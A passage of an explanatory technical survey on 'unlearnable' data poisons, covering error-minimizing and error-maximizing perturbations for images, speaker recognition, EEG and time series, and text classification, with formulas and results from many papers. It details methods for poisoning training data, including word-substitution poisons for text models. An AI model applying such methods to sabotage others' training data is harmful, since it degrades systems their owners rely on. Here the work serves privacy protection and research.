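# Error-minimizing and error-maximizing data poisons beyond images: text, speech, graphs, point clouds and image–text models

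## Poisons that make images useless for training, 2021

Unlearnable data is data that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model trained on it does poorly on unaltered data. An altered photograph looks normal to a person. A model trained on such photographs fits them almost perfectly but fails on unaltered ones. Researchers developed the technique mainly to protect against scraping, the automated collection of personal material from the internet for training. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual example of a private company that gathered more than three billion face images without consent for commercial recognition models. Below, the protector is the party who alters data before release, and the trainer is the party who trains on it without permission.

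Data poisoning is any alteration of training data meant to harm the resulting model. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes one kind, unlearnable data, from the better-known adversarial examples and backdoors. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that is already trained. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted during training, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Unlearnable data acts during training and lowers the model's performance on all inputs. Someone protecting a photograph this way has only one attempt, because nobody can recall the photograph once it is public, and must make it without knowing what model the trainer will use.

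The two main methods date from 2021 and began with image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. One method lowers the model's error on each training picture and the other raises it, yet surprisingly both make the pictures useless for training.

### Lowering the loss

The training loss measures how far a model's predictions on its training examples are from the correct labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and so determines the direction of each step. Clean test accuracy is the share of unaltered images, kept out of training, that the trained model classifies correctly.

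A gradient with respect to the pixels of a picture is as easy to compute as one with respect to the parameters. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, used this to remove the training signal. If a small change to a picture brings the loss on it close to zero, almost nothing is left to push the parameters anywhere, and the picture should teach the model very little. A change chosen this way is an error-minimizing perturbation. The protector looks for one by solving a min-min problem, given here in the notation of Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, slightly adapted:

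$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation added to the image. The protector uses a surrogate model $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in place of the trainer's unknown model. The loss is $\mathcal{L}$. The constraint under the inner minimum prevents any pixel value from changing by more than the budget, $\epsilon$.

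Nobody can solve the two minimizations exactly for a deep network, so Huang and colleagues alternate between them. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training, they train the surrogate for ten steps on the images as currently perturbed. They then freeze the surrogate and go through the whole training set, taking twenty steps on each image. Each step moves every pixel value by a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips any change that exceeds the budget. They repeat both stages until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. They deliberately keep each round of surrogate training short, probably because a surrogate trained for longer would already have fitted the real content of the images, leaving the perturbations little loss to remove.

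That is the sample-wise version, with a separate perturbation for each picture. In the class-wise version, all pictures of a class share one perturbation, which the protector builds up over many examples of the class. This takes about 10% of the computation of an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for the sample-wise version, but a trainer can discover the perturbation more easily.

### Raising the loss

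Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, dropped the alternation. They trained a surrogate on clean data in the ordinary way, fixed its parameters at the resulting values $\theta^*$, and looked for the perturbations that raise its loss the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Error-maximizing perturbations are made with the standard method for adversarial examples, here run for 250 steps per picture. The new step was to put the altered pictures into a training set with their original, correct labels. The optimizer is the same as for error-minimizing perturbations, with the sign of each step reversed.

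The class-targeted variant pushes each image toward a particular wrong label instead of just away from the right one. The protector fixes a rule $g$ that sends every class to some other class, then chooses perturbations $\delta_i$ that minimize $\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(y_i))$. For instance, the perturbations push every hen image toward "ostrich", though its label in the released data is still "hen". Targeting made little difference on CIFAR-10 but a large one on ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, the untargeted poison cut accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the class-targeted one cut it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted perturbations push most pictures toward the same few classes, and so carry little information about which of the 1,000 labels a picture has.

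Either way, the protector needs a model already trained on clean data. The protector can then poison pictures one at a time, which suits a social network that receives them gradually.

### The CIFAR-10 result and its budget

The standard test uses ResNet-18, a modest-sized image classifier, and a budget of 8/255. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and the protector may change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Huang and colleagues call changes of this size imperceptible, based on earlier work on adversarial examples rather than their own viewing test, so the budget is best treated as a convention for "hard to notice at a glance". Fowl and colleagues use "almost imperceptible" only for 4/255 and note that users who want cleaner pictures can lower the budget. At 4/255, their untargeted poison still cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 40.14%, less than half its normal level.

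The table gives clean test accuracy, in percent, when every training image is perturbed. The last column comes from new measurements by Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Training data | Fowl and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56 | 94.66 | 94.45 |
| Random noise | 90.52 | not measured | 94.11 |
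| Error-minimizing | 19.85 | 13.20 | 24.17 |
| Error-maximizing | 6.25 | 22.51 (class-targeted) | 11.21 |

Random noise lowers accuracy by a few points at most, so the damage depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. The poisons also work on models other than the one used to make them. Huang and colleagues computed their perturbations on ResNet-18 and measured accuracies of 18.89% on the larger ResNet-50 and 29.00% on VGG-11, an older design. But results for the same poison differ by ten points or more between laboratories, and the ranking of the two poisons also changes, so a gap of that size between papers is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

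A more fundamental disagreement in 2021 was over whether sample-wise error-maximizing perturbations stop a network from learning. Huang and colleagues tried them and reported that the network still learned. They ran 20 optimization steps, while Fowl and colleagues ran 250 and also included random cropping and similar augmentations when computing the perturbations. Whichever difference mattered, later measurements support Fowl and colleagues.

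### Two routes to a shortcut

A shortcut is an easy feature that predicts the label in the altered data and is absent from clean data. Yu and colleagues looked for one by giving each perturbation the label of its picture and fitting a linear model, a simple classifier that can only add up weighted pixel values, to the perturbations alone. The model fitted the error-minimizing perturbations with 100% accuracy, the class-targeted error-maximizing ones with 100% and the untargeted ones with 91.5%. The same kind of model fitted to the clean pictures reached only 49.9%, because telling a cat from a dog takes a deep network.

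It is fairly clear how this happens with error-minimizing perturbations. Training updates the surrogate model and the perturbations together to lower the loss, and a faint pattern that marks the label lowers it fastest. Such patterns can also work without optimization. When Huang and colleagues added one fixed pattern of random noise to the images in each class, the network stopped learning anything useful after about fifteen epochs, although a trainer who stopped before then could avoid the effect.

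Error-maximizing poisons work less directly. To make a model trained on clean data (the surrogate) misclassify a dog as a cat, the perturbation has to add features that the surrogate uses to recognize cats, while the picture keeps the label "dog". Over thousands of pictures, the trainer's model learns that faint cat features mean "dog", and it then classifies clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found this pattern of confusions. They also found that networks with 99.99% accuracy on the poisoned training pictures correctly classified only 6.16% of the clean versions. When they trained on the poisoned pictures relabelled with the surrogate's predicted classes, accuracy on the clean test set rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The perturbations therefore carried real class information under the wrong labels, which also explains why accuracy had fallen below the 10% expected of a model that had learned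 nothing.

Yu and colleagues then showed that linearly separable perturbations are enough to make a poison. Without using a model, they generated random points in well-separated clusters, one per class, stretched them into small square patches and added them to the images at a similar scale. This took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing perturbations, and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.54%.

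A poison can work without being linearly separable, though. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tested a poison built from autoregressive patterns, in which nearby pixel values follow a fixed rule. A linear model fits these perturbations worse than it fits clean pictures (39.58% against 53.88%), but Zhu and colleagues measured a clean test accuracy of only 17.41% under this poison. They also note that linear classifiers trained on poisoned pictures keep more than 30% accuracy on clean ones, while deep networks can fall to 10%. They propose measuring instead how much information a network's features of a poisoned picture share with its features of the clean original. Across ten kinds of perturbation, including random noise, the loss of shared information and the loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78. This result is suggestive,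 and it fits the idea of a shortcut fairly well if the shortcut doesn't have to be linear.

The two poisons differ in how much a network still learns from the poisoned data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer of poisoned networks, using 5,000 clean images. The network trained on class-targeted error-maximizing data then reached 69.99% accuracy. The one trained on sample-wise error-minimizing data reached 39.56%, hardly better than the 35.97% of a network with random parameters. A poisoned network can therefore have learned a good deal despite a low test score, particularly under the error-maximizing poison, so people who protect images for privacy should not rely on that score alone.

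### Partial coverage and adversarial training

All these results assume that the protector has altered every picture the trainer uses. Coverage (the share of pictures altered) is rarely complete outside a laboratory. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise error-minimizing perturbations, the trained model reached 86.85% clean test accuracy, compared with 84.30% for training on the clean 20% alone. With 40% altered, accuracy was 93.10%, less than two points below normal. The error-maximizing poison behaves the same way. In the experiments of Fowl and colleagues, a model trained on a 90% poisoned set still reached 85.34%.

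The altered pictures therefore contributed almost nothing to training, as their owners wanted, but the trainer still has a good classifier. Spoiling the model requires altering nearly all of the data, but people who only want to make their own pictures useless for training may need to alter much less, provided that they cover a whole class. Huang and colleagues altered the pictures of 50 people in a face collection of 10,575 people, and the resulting model recognized those 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. However, the model could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because pictures of the other 10,525 people had taught it what distinguishes faces.

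Adversarial training weakens both poisons. At every step, the trainer replaces each picture with the version within a small radius that gives the highest loss, so the model relies less on features that a slight change can erase. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that lowering this worst-case loss on poisoned data also lowers an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the original data. With a radius of 4/255, Fu and colleagues got 88.62% accuracy from error-minimizing data and 88.02% from error-maximizing data, compared with 89.51% from clean data. Adversarial training takes more computing time and lowers accuracy by about five points even on clean data. Fu and colleagues also built a more resistant perturbation that limited accuracy under adversarial training to 48.16%. Other methods now counter the original error-minimizing poison. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026),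 in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, recovered 80.0% accuracy from error-minimizing CIFAR-10 by learning which distortions of the pictures best break the shortcut.

### Reading results outside image classification

A poison's effect is how far it lowers a model's accuracy from the clean-trained score toward chance, the accuracy of random guessing. With equally common classes, chance is 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Huang and colleagues lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.96% to 14.81% on CIFAR-100. The poisoned CIFAR-100 score is lower, but it is about fifteen times chance, while the CIFAR-10 score is about twice chance.

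Pretrained models need a baseline other than chance, because they have already learned from other data and may do the task passably before fine-tuning (further training on the task's own data). That baseline is the model's zero-shot level, its score before any fine-tuning. If the model is still at that level after fine-tuning on altered data, it has learned nothing from the data and the protector has fully succeeded, however far the score is from chance. A score below that level means that the altered data damaged an ability the model already had.

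The recipes depend on four features of image classification that another domain may lack. One is that pixel values are nearly continuous, so a gradient step of any size makes sense, whereas a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Another is a perceptual norm, a simple number that roughly tracks what people notice. Without one, it is hard to set a fair perturbation budget.

Some image models also train without class labels. In *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) tried to protect pictures from image generators, which learn to produce pictures rather than label them. Without labels, they could not plant a shortcut to a class, so they alternated between training the generator and raising its loss, and measured the quality of its output. They used budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, two and four times the usual one. At 16/255, a standard measure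 of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better, rose from 3.83 to 56.52. Random noise alone raised it to 31.50, although it had done little harm in the classifier experiments.

The 2021 results are for models trained from scratch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that starting from a pretrained model already weakens error-minimizing perturbations on images.

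## Speaker recognition and time series, 2022–2024

Of the domains beyond images, recorded sound and sensor readings are the most similar to images. A digital recording is a long list of nearly continuous numbers, so gradient steps work on it much as they do on pixels. Many tasks also give each recording a single class label, such as the person speaking or the command spoken. The main new difficulty is that trainers cut long recordings into clips, often at random points, so a perturbation computed for one position in time may reach the model at another.

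### Shifting the features of speech

An early attempt on voices bypassed the model's loss. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *WaveFuzz*, attacked the features that most speech systems compute before any learning takes place, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To get them, a program cuts the recording into short frames, measures each frame's energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing is, takes logarithms and applies one more transform. WaveFuzz searches for a small perturbation $\delta$ that moves these features a long way:

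$$\min_{\delta}\ -\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|_2+\alpha\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Here $M(x)$ is the MFCCs of recording $x$, and the weight $\alpha$, set to 0.1, balances quietness against effect. The search stops once the features have moved a preset distance. Ge and colleagues use a surrogate model only to find what distance is enough to change a model's output.

WaveFuzz resembles error maximization in that it pushes each example away from where a trained model would normally place it. But it uses neither labels nor a loss, so nothing makes all the recordings of one speaker move in the same direction, and a model is less likely to learn a shortcut to the speaker's label. The overview *SoK* (2026) classifies label-free image methods of this type as "feature dissimilarization", separately from error-maximizing methods.

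Ge and colleagues altered at most 10% of the training data. Four models trained from scratch on this data to recognize speakers or spoken commands lost between 2.5 and 7.9 points of accuracy. Random noise of the same loudness lowered accuracy by 2.3 and 1.2 points in the two models tested with it. Fine-tuning only on altered recordings lowered accuracy more, by 30 points from 82.20% in one speaker-recognition model.

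The accuracy losses in models trained from scratch are surprisingly large next to the image results, where altering 40% of the images lowered accuracy by less than two points. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. One model lost more accuracy with 0.5% of its data altered (3.39 points) than with 10% (2.48 points), and in one run random noise improved accuracy by 2.77 points. WaveFuzz can't be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 poisons because no from-scratch run altered all of the training data.

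The usual budget for audio is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{A_{\text{speech}}}{A_{\text{noise}}}$$

Each $A$ is a root-mean-square amplitude, a kind of average size of the wave. A higher ratio means quieter noise, and an increase of 20 decibels (dB) means the noise has a tenth of the amplitude. WaveFuzz used ratios of roughly 4 to 11 dB, so its noise had between a quarter and two thirds of the amplitude of the speech, which is easy to hear. Twenty volunteers judged 59.5% of the altered command recordings "normal", compared with 94.5% of the originals. They still identified the word correctly 90.5% of the time in the altered recordings, compared with 96.0% in the originals.

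### Error-minimizing noise for voices

In *HiddenSpeaker*, Zhang and Huang (2024) applied error minimization to speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. A network for this task first learns to classify the speakers in its training set. It then turns any recording into a list of numbers called a voiceprint, and the system attributes two recordings to the same person if their voiceprints are similar enough.

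Zhang and Huang found it hard to bring a speaker network to the target loss with the alternating recipe used for images, so they dropped its outer loop, the training of the surrogate. They keep the network $g$ fixed and adjust only the noise $\delta_i$ on each recording $x_i$ with speaker label $y_i$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le 0.005}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is faster, but it does not use the short surrogate training of Huang and colleagues, which probably left more loss for the perturbations to remove. Enough loss evidently remains here, possibly because the loss function used for speaker networks requires a wide margin between speakers and so stays above zero even when the network identifies the right speaker.

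Two penalties then make the noise harder to hear. The first compares spectra: a short-time Fourier transform measures the strength of each frequency in each short stretch of the recording, and the penalty grows with the distance between the original and altered results. The second uses short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), a score from 0 to 1 that predicts how well people will understand degraded speech. It correlates the rise and fall of loudness in the original and the altered recording across 15 frequency bands. The full objective is

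$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}+0.005\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spectrum}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{STOI}}$$

Zhang and Huang also place the noise in the high-amplitude parts of the recording, guessing that networks attend to these parts most. They do not compare this with other placements, so its contribution is unknown.

They measured the effect with the equal error rate. A verification system can wrongly accept a stranger or wrongly reject the right person, and a stricter similarity threshold makes the first error less common but the second more common. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, so a perfect system scores 0% and guessing scores 50%. The table gives results in percent for training on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews whose training set has 1,211 speakers.

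| Network | Clean | Random noise | Error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 4.83 | 5.26 | 24.92 |
| DS-TDNN | 5.25 | 5.99 | 22.40 |
| MFA-Conformer | 5.29 | 5.94 | 25.11 |
| MFA-TDNN | 4.94 | 5.76 | 28.55 |

Each figure is the lowest error rate during 30 epochs of training, so stopping early would not have helped a trainer. The direction of the noise clearly matters, as it did for images, but the damage is smaller. For ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker network, the error rate moved 44% of the way from its clean value to chance, compared with 88% for CIFAR-10 accuracy under the original error-minimizing poison.

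Zhang and Huang regard training as having failed at such error rates, which is a fair judgment for a system that controls access. The minimum detection cost, which weights the two kinds of error by how much each matters, supports them. A system that ignores the recordings scores 1 on the usual scale, and ECAPA-TDNN's score rose from 0.301 to 0.947. But a network that still gets about three decisions in four right has learned something about voices, so the recordings were far from useless as training data.

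Computing noise for all 148,641 recordings took only about three hours on one graphics processor, or 70 milliseconds each. Zhang and Huang also computed noise from a single recording per speaker and added it to all of that speaker's other recordings. The error rate for ECAPA-TDNN fell as low as 20.0% during training and ended at 25.3%, so a person could compute one pattern and reuse it. Noise made with MFA-TDNN also worked on the other three networks, with error rates between 23.5% and 26.4%, but all four designs are recent and closely related.

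### How loud the noise is

The other measurements suggest that the limit of 0.005 applies to a waveform scaled to run from −1 to 1. Without the penalties, the mean squared size of the ECAPA-TDNN noise was about $9.5\times10^{-6}$, which gives a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.0031. The SNR was 22.2 dB, so the speech had an amplitude of about 0.04. That fits the −1 to 1 scale and rules out raw 16-bit integers, which run into the thousands. On this scale, a change of 0.005 is 0.25% of the full range. The image limit of 8/255 is 3.1% of the range, about twelve times as much.

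However, speech uses only a small part of its range most of the time, and the two budgets are close relative to the signal. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.2 dB, the noise has 7.8% of the amplitude of the speech. With the penalties, the ratio rose to 26.6 dB, or 4.7%. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of half the maximum, changing every value by the full 8/255 adds noise at 6.3% of the signal, or 24 dB. HiddenSpeaker therefore used roughly the same relative budget as the image experiments and had about half the effect.

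The penalties weakened the poison only slightly. For MFA-TDNN, the error rate went from 28.5% to 26.1%, while the noise's amplitude fell by around 40%. It is less certain whether anyone can hear the noise. Zhang and Huang call it nearly imperceptible based on the SNR, the mean squared error and a visual comparison of waveforms. They used intelligibility to shape the noise but did not report the resulting scores, and they ran no listening test. SNR is a rough guide to audibility, since loud speech can mask noise that would be obvious in a pause. Later work on voice cloning, such as *SafeSpeech* (2025), uses the same pair of measures.

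### Recurrent networks and partly protected series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heart trace or the power use of a house. In *Unlearnable Examples For Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) worked with recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read, called the hidden state. A change at step 10 alters the hidden state at every later step, so perturbations at different times interfere with one another, and a small early change can grow. Computing the noise also requires following the gradient back through every step.

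Noise spread evenly over a series thus affects some stretches more than others. Jiang and colleagues wanted control over where it acts, so that, for example, someone could protect one speaker's turns in a recorded conversation and leave the rest usable. They mark the protected steps with a control vector $v$, which is 1 on those steps and 0 elsewhere, and solve

$$\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho}\Big|\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i\odot v_i),y_i\big)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i\odot(1-v_i)),y_i\big)\Big|$$

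The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The first loss is for the series with noise on the protected part, and the second is for the series with that part blanked out. With $\alpha=1$, as in the experiments, making the two losses equal should mean that the network learns no more from the protected part than from a gap. Error minimization, by contrast, drives the loss toward zero. If the whole series is protected, the second loss is that of an empty series, so the noise should keep the loss at about the level of guessing.

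The limit $\rho$ was 5% of the largest value in each series. Across ten datasets, a network trained on clean data averaged 84.3% accuracy. The average fell to 12.2% when noise covered 20% of each series, 7.7% when it covered half, and 4.6% when it covered the whole series. When half of each series was blanked out instead, the average was 70.2%.

Taken at face value, these are the strongest results for any signal, but they are odd. If the noise made the protected half as uninformative as a gap in the data, accuracy should have stayed near 70%. The fall to 7.7% means that the network also stopped learning from the unprotected half. A shortcut would have this effect, which the control vector was supposed to prevent.

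The accuracies are also implausibly low. One of the datasets, Earthquakes, has only two classes, so guessing scores about 50%, yet the network trained on fully altered data scored 3.1%. Reversing its answers would give 96.9%, far above the 72.5% of the network trained on clean data. Error-maximizing poisons can push accuracy below chance by attaching one class's features to another's label, but nothing in this objective swaps labels. Until someone reproduces the figures, they are weak evidence about how well error minimization works on recurrent networks.

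Jiang and colleagues also trained generators of synthetic time series on data in which half the samples of one class had been altered. Classifiers trained on the generators' output scored below 10% on average on real data, a drop of more than 60 percentage points. Image classifiers lose little accuracy when a similar share of their training data is altered. Generators may be more sensitive to poisoning, but a difference this large should also be replicated.

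### Filters in place of optimized noise

As with images, a protector can make a shortcut for sound without optimization. *PosCUDA* (Gokul and Dubnov, 2024) adapts *CUDA* (2023), an image method that blurs all pictures of a class with the same randomly chosen filter. *CUDA* cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 18.48%, between the results for the error-minimizing and class-targeted error-maximizing poisons in the same comparison. Because blurring a whole recording can make speech hard to follow, *PosCUDA* filters only a short patch, using a secret key to choose the filter and the patch's position for each class. It needs no surrogate model or gradients and takes almost no computing time.

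Gokul and Dubnov's patch is 240 values long. Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken words lasting about a second each, has 16,000 values per second according to *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025), so the patch lasts 15 milliseconds. With the weaker of two filter settings, a convolutional network trained on the altered recordings scored about 7% on clean ones, down from 90.52%. Chance for 35 words is about 3%. The network scored 99.8% when they filtered the test recordings in the same way and failed again when they gave each class another class's patch, which directly shows that it had learned the patches as a shortcut.

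The protection depends heavily on the model. A transformer still reached 60.77% accuracy with the weaker filter, against 66.80% on clean data, but the stronger filter brought it down to 32.29%. The main result is also uncertain, because Gokul and Dubnov's text and the column headings in their table disagree about which numbers belong to the patch and which to a version that filters the entire recording. The figures here follow the text. If the headings are right, the patch hardly works, with the convolutional network at 82.30%.

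### Time shifts and other augmentation

Augmentation means altering training examples at random so that a model learns to ignore differences that don't matter. An obvious augmentation for sound is a shift in time. The best evidence on how shifts affect these poisons comes from electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. Public EEG datasets are meant for tasks such as recognizing which hand a person imagines moving, but someone could also use them to train a model to identify the people recorded. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *User-wise Perturbations for User Identity Protection in EEG-Based BCIs*, tried to prevent this identification while keeping the data useful for its intended tasks, by adding one fixed pattern to all of a person's recordings.

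Across six datasets and three networks, identification accuracy averaged 76.35% after training on clean data. It fell to 9.14% with error-minimizing patterns, 10.96% with error-maximizing ones and 12.58% with random ones, while chance averages about 7%. Accuracy on the intended tasks dropped by less than two points. As with images, a random pattern works well if every example of a class shares it. The largest allowed change was between 0.3 and 1 times the standard deviation of the person's signal, which is many times what HiddenSpeaker used relative to speech.

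These models were tested on unaltered recordings, which turns out to be essential. *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier method from the same laboratory that cut identification from 70.01% to at most 21.36%, but the test recordings were perturbed as well. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on clean recordings, the method gave good protection in only one of nine combinations of dataset and network. In the other eight, the networks had mostly learned to identify people, but the perturbed test recordings had hidden this.

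The table gives identification accuracy, in percent, when the trainer randomly shifted the recordings in time. The dataset has nine people, so chance accuracy is 11.1%.

| Pattern | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 23.81 | 48.64 | 66.70 |
| Error-minimizing, made with shuffled recordings | 13.79 | 23.97 | 30.56 |
| Error-maximizing, one surrogate | 15.73 | 15.02 | 26.39 |
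| Error-maximizing, three surrogates | 16.82 | 13.78 | 24.06 |

Ordinary error-minimizing noise lost much of its effect. Chen and colleagues partly restored it by cutting the recordings into pieces and joining them in random order while computing the noise, so that the noise had to work at any position. Error-maximizing noise kept more of its effect without this step, perhaps because it imitates real features of the signal, which a network has to recognize at any position. The effect of shifts varies between datasets. On another one, with ten people, they raised identification accuracy under ordinary error-minimizing noise to at most 17.86%.

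For HiddenSpeaker, Zhang and Huang optimized their noise for a clip at a fixed position in each recording and trained the networks on clips from the same position. They acknowledge this limitation and say they did not test augmentation. Speech researchers routinely add reverberation, music, noise or other voices to training recordings, as in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026). The error rates of around 25% therefore apply to a trainer who takes clips from the position the protector expected and adds nothing to them. Taking clips from random positions might by itself lower those rates considerably.

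Watermarking, a related technique, provides some more encouraging evidence. *CBW* (2025) plants a watermark in speaker-verification data so that the data's owner can later prove that someone trained on it. The watermark mostly survived SpecAugment, a standard augmentation that blanks out blocks of time and frequency. But a poison has to keep the network from learning the voice, not just leave a detectable trace.

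PosCUDA looks more vulnerable. Gokul and Dubnov describe it as robust to augmentation but report no experiment testing this. Ordinary training on Speech Commands, as in *Sparse Binarization for Fast Keyword Spotting* (2024), shifts recordings by up to 100 milliseconds in either direction, more than six times the length of the patch. That would break the link between the patch's position and the spoken word, leaving only the filter as a clue. Filters can also be countered, at least for images: *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) recovered 55.25 points of CIFAR-10 accuracy when training on CUDA's blurred pictures by randomly sharpening them and removing certain frequencies. Gokul and Dubnov also concede that the trainer can cut the patch out of a long recording.

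### Speech recognition

Turning speech into text is a much larger use of voice data than recognizing speakers, but the poisons have had almost no effect on it. Ge and colleagues tried WaveFuzz on Kaldi, an established speech-recognition toolkit. With 10% of the training data altered, the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, rose by only 0.42 points. With 0.5% altered, it fell by 0.29 points. They attribute these results to Kaldi's more complicated and robust model.

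The form of the task is probably part of the reason. *VenoMave* (2020), which poisons speech recognizers so that they mistranscribe chosen words, explains that a recognizer splits sound into overlapping frames and maps them to a sequence of words. A recording therefore has no single label that a faint pattern could stand for. A shortcut would have to mark each word or sound when it occurs, in recordings where the same sounds recur in many different combinations.

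Researchers have done little work on this since. *SoK*, from May 2026, includes a table of major methods that lists only PosCUDA for audio classification and none for speech recognition. The table is not exhaustive, since it omits HiddenSpeaker, but most of the audio methods it includes protect voices and music from generative models.

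## Text classification and question answering, 2023

Plain gradient descent can adjust pixels and sound in small steps, but it cannot pick a replacement word, because there are no intermediate values between words such as "film" and "movie". Text also has no counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because a single substitution can ruin a sentence. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) gives the example of "I love you" turning into "I the you".

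They wanted to stop companies from training models on people's posts to predict political affiliation, age, gender or feelings about sensitive topics, and they knew of no earlier work of this kind on text. They kept the min-min problem of Huang and colleagues but redefined the perturbation as a substitution:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{(p,\,s)}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i[p\to s]),\,y_i\big)$$

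Here $x_i[p\to s]$ is text $x_i$ with the word at position $p$ replaced by the word $s$. The budget is one substitution per text.

### Scoring substitutions with a gradient

A language network first looks up each word in a table and retrieves its embedding, a list of continuous values (300 in these experiments) that represents the word in all later computation. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to every embedding, even though only the entries in the table correspond to real words. *HotFlip* (2017) made adversarial examples by using this gradient to estimate which swap of one character or word would raise a classifier's loss the most. Li and colleagues instead look for the swap that lowers the loss the most.

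If $e_w$ is the embedding of the original word and $e_s$ that of its replacement, the estimated change in the loss is

$$(e_s-e_w)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_w}\mathcal{L}$$

As a toy example, suppose a positive review contains the words "warm film", with embeddings (3, 1) for "warm" and (1, 0) for "film". Let the gradient be (−0.3, 0) at "warm" and (−0.2, 0.1) at "film". The dot product of the gradient and the original word's embedding is then −0.9 for "warm" and −0.2 for "film".

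| Substitution | New embedding | Product with gradient | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| film → picture | (2, 1) | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| film → movie | (1, 1) | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| film → bore | (−1, 2) | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| warm → mild | (2, 0) | −0.6 | +0.3 |

The best choice is "picture", the only word here that should lower the loss. But the formula in *Make Text Unlearnable* uses only the product for the new word and leaves out the original. This doesn't change the ranking within a single position, because every candidate's score is off by the same amount. The omission can matter when the search ranks candidates from all positions together. For example, "mild" has the lowest product in the table, yet it would raise the loss. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) restates the score with the original embedding subtracted. If the 2023 program followed the printed formula, some of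 its substitutions were probably not the best available.

The estimate is fast because one forward pass, one backward pass and one matrix multiplication score every word in the vocabulary at every position. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the alternative is a forward pass for each possible swap, which means about 190,000 passes for a 19-word sentence and a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

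The estimate is crude because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. Li and colleagues report that in their experiments it always predicted the direction of the change in loss correctly, but not the size. In one example with an untrained network, it predicted that the loss would fall by 0.0004, but it fell from 0.6931 to 0.6833, about 25 times as much. A model that gives each of two classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.6931, so the network was still more or less guessing after the "error-minimizing" change. The image method brings the loss close to zero.

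A similarity filter is meant to preserve the text's meaning by rejecting any word replacement unless the cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings is at least 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, "award-winning" can replace "charming". At 0.9 the replacement is "lovely", which is closer in meaning, but the search is much slower and the altered text is less effective at stopping a model from learning. The filter still allows some strange replacements, such as changing "humor and lightness" to "humor and commander-in-chief" in a review praising a film.

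### One word in nineteen, or in a hundred

The experiments used three standard datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. AG-News contains news articles in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. SQuAD pairs questions with passages, and the model has to mark the span that answers each question.

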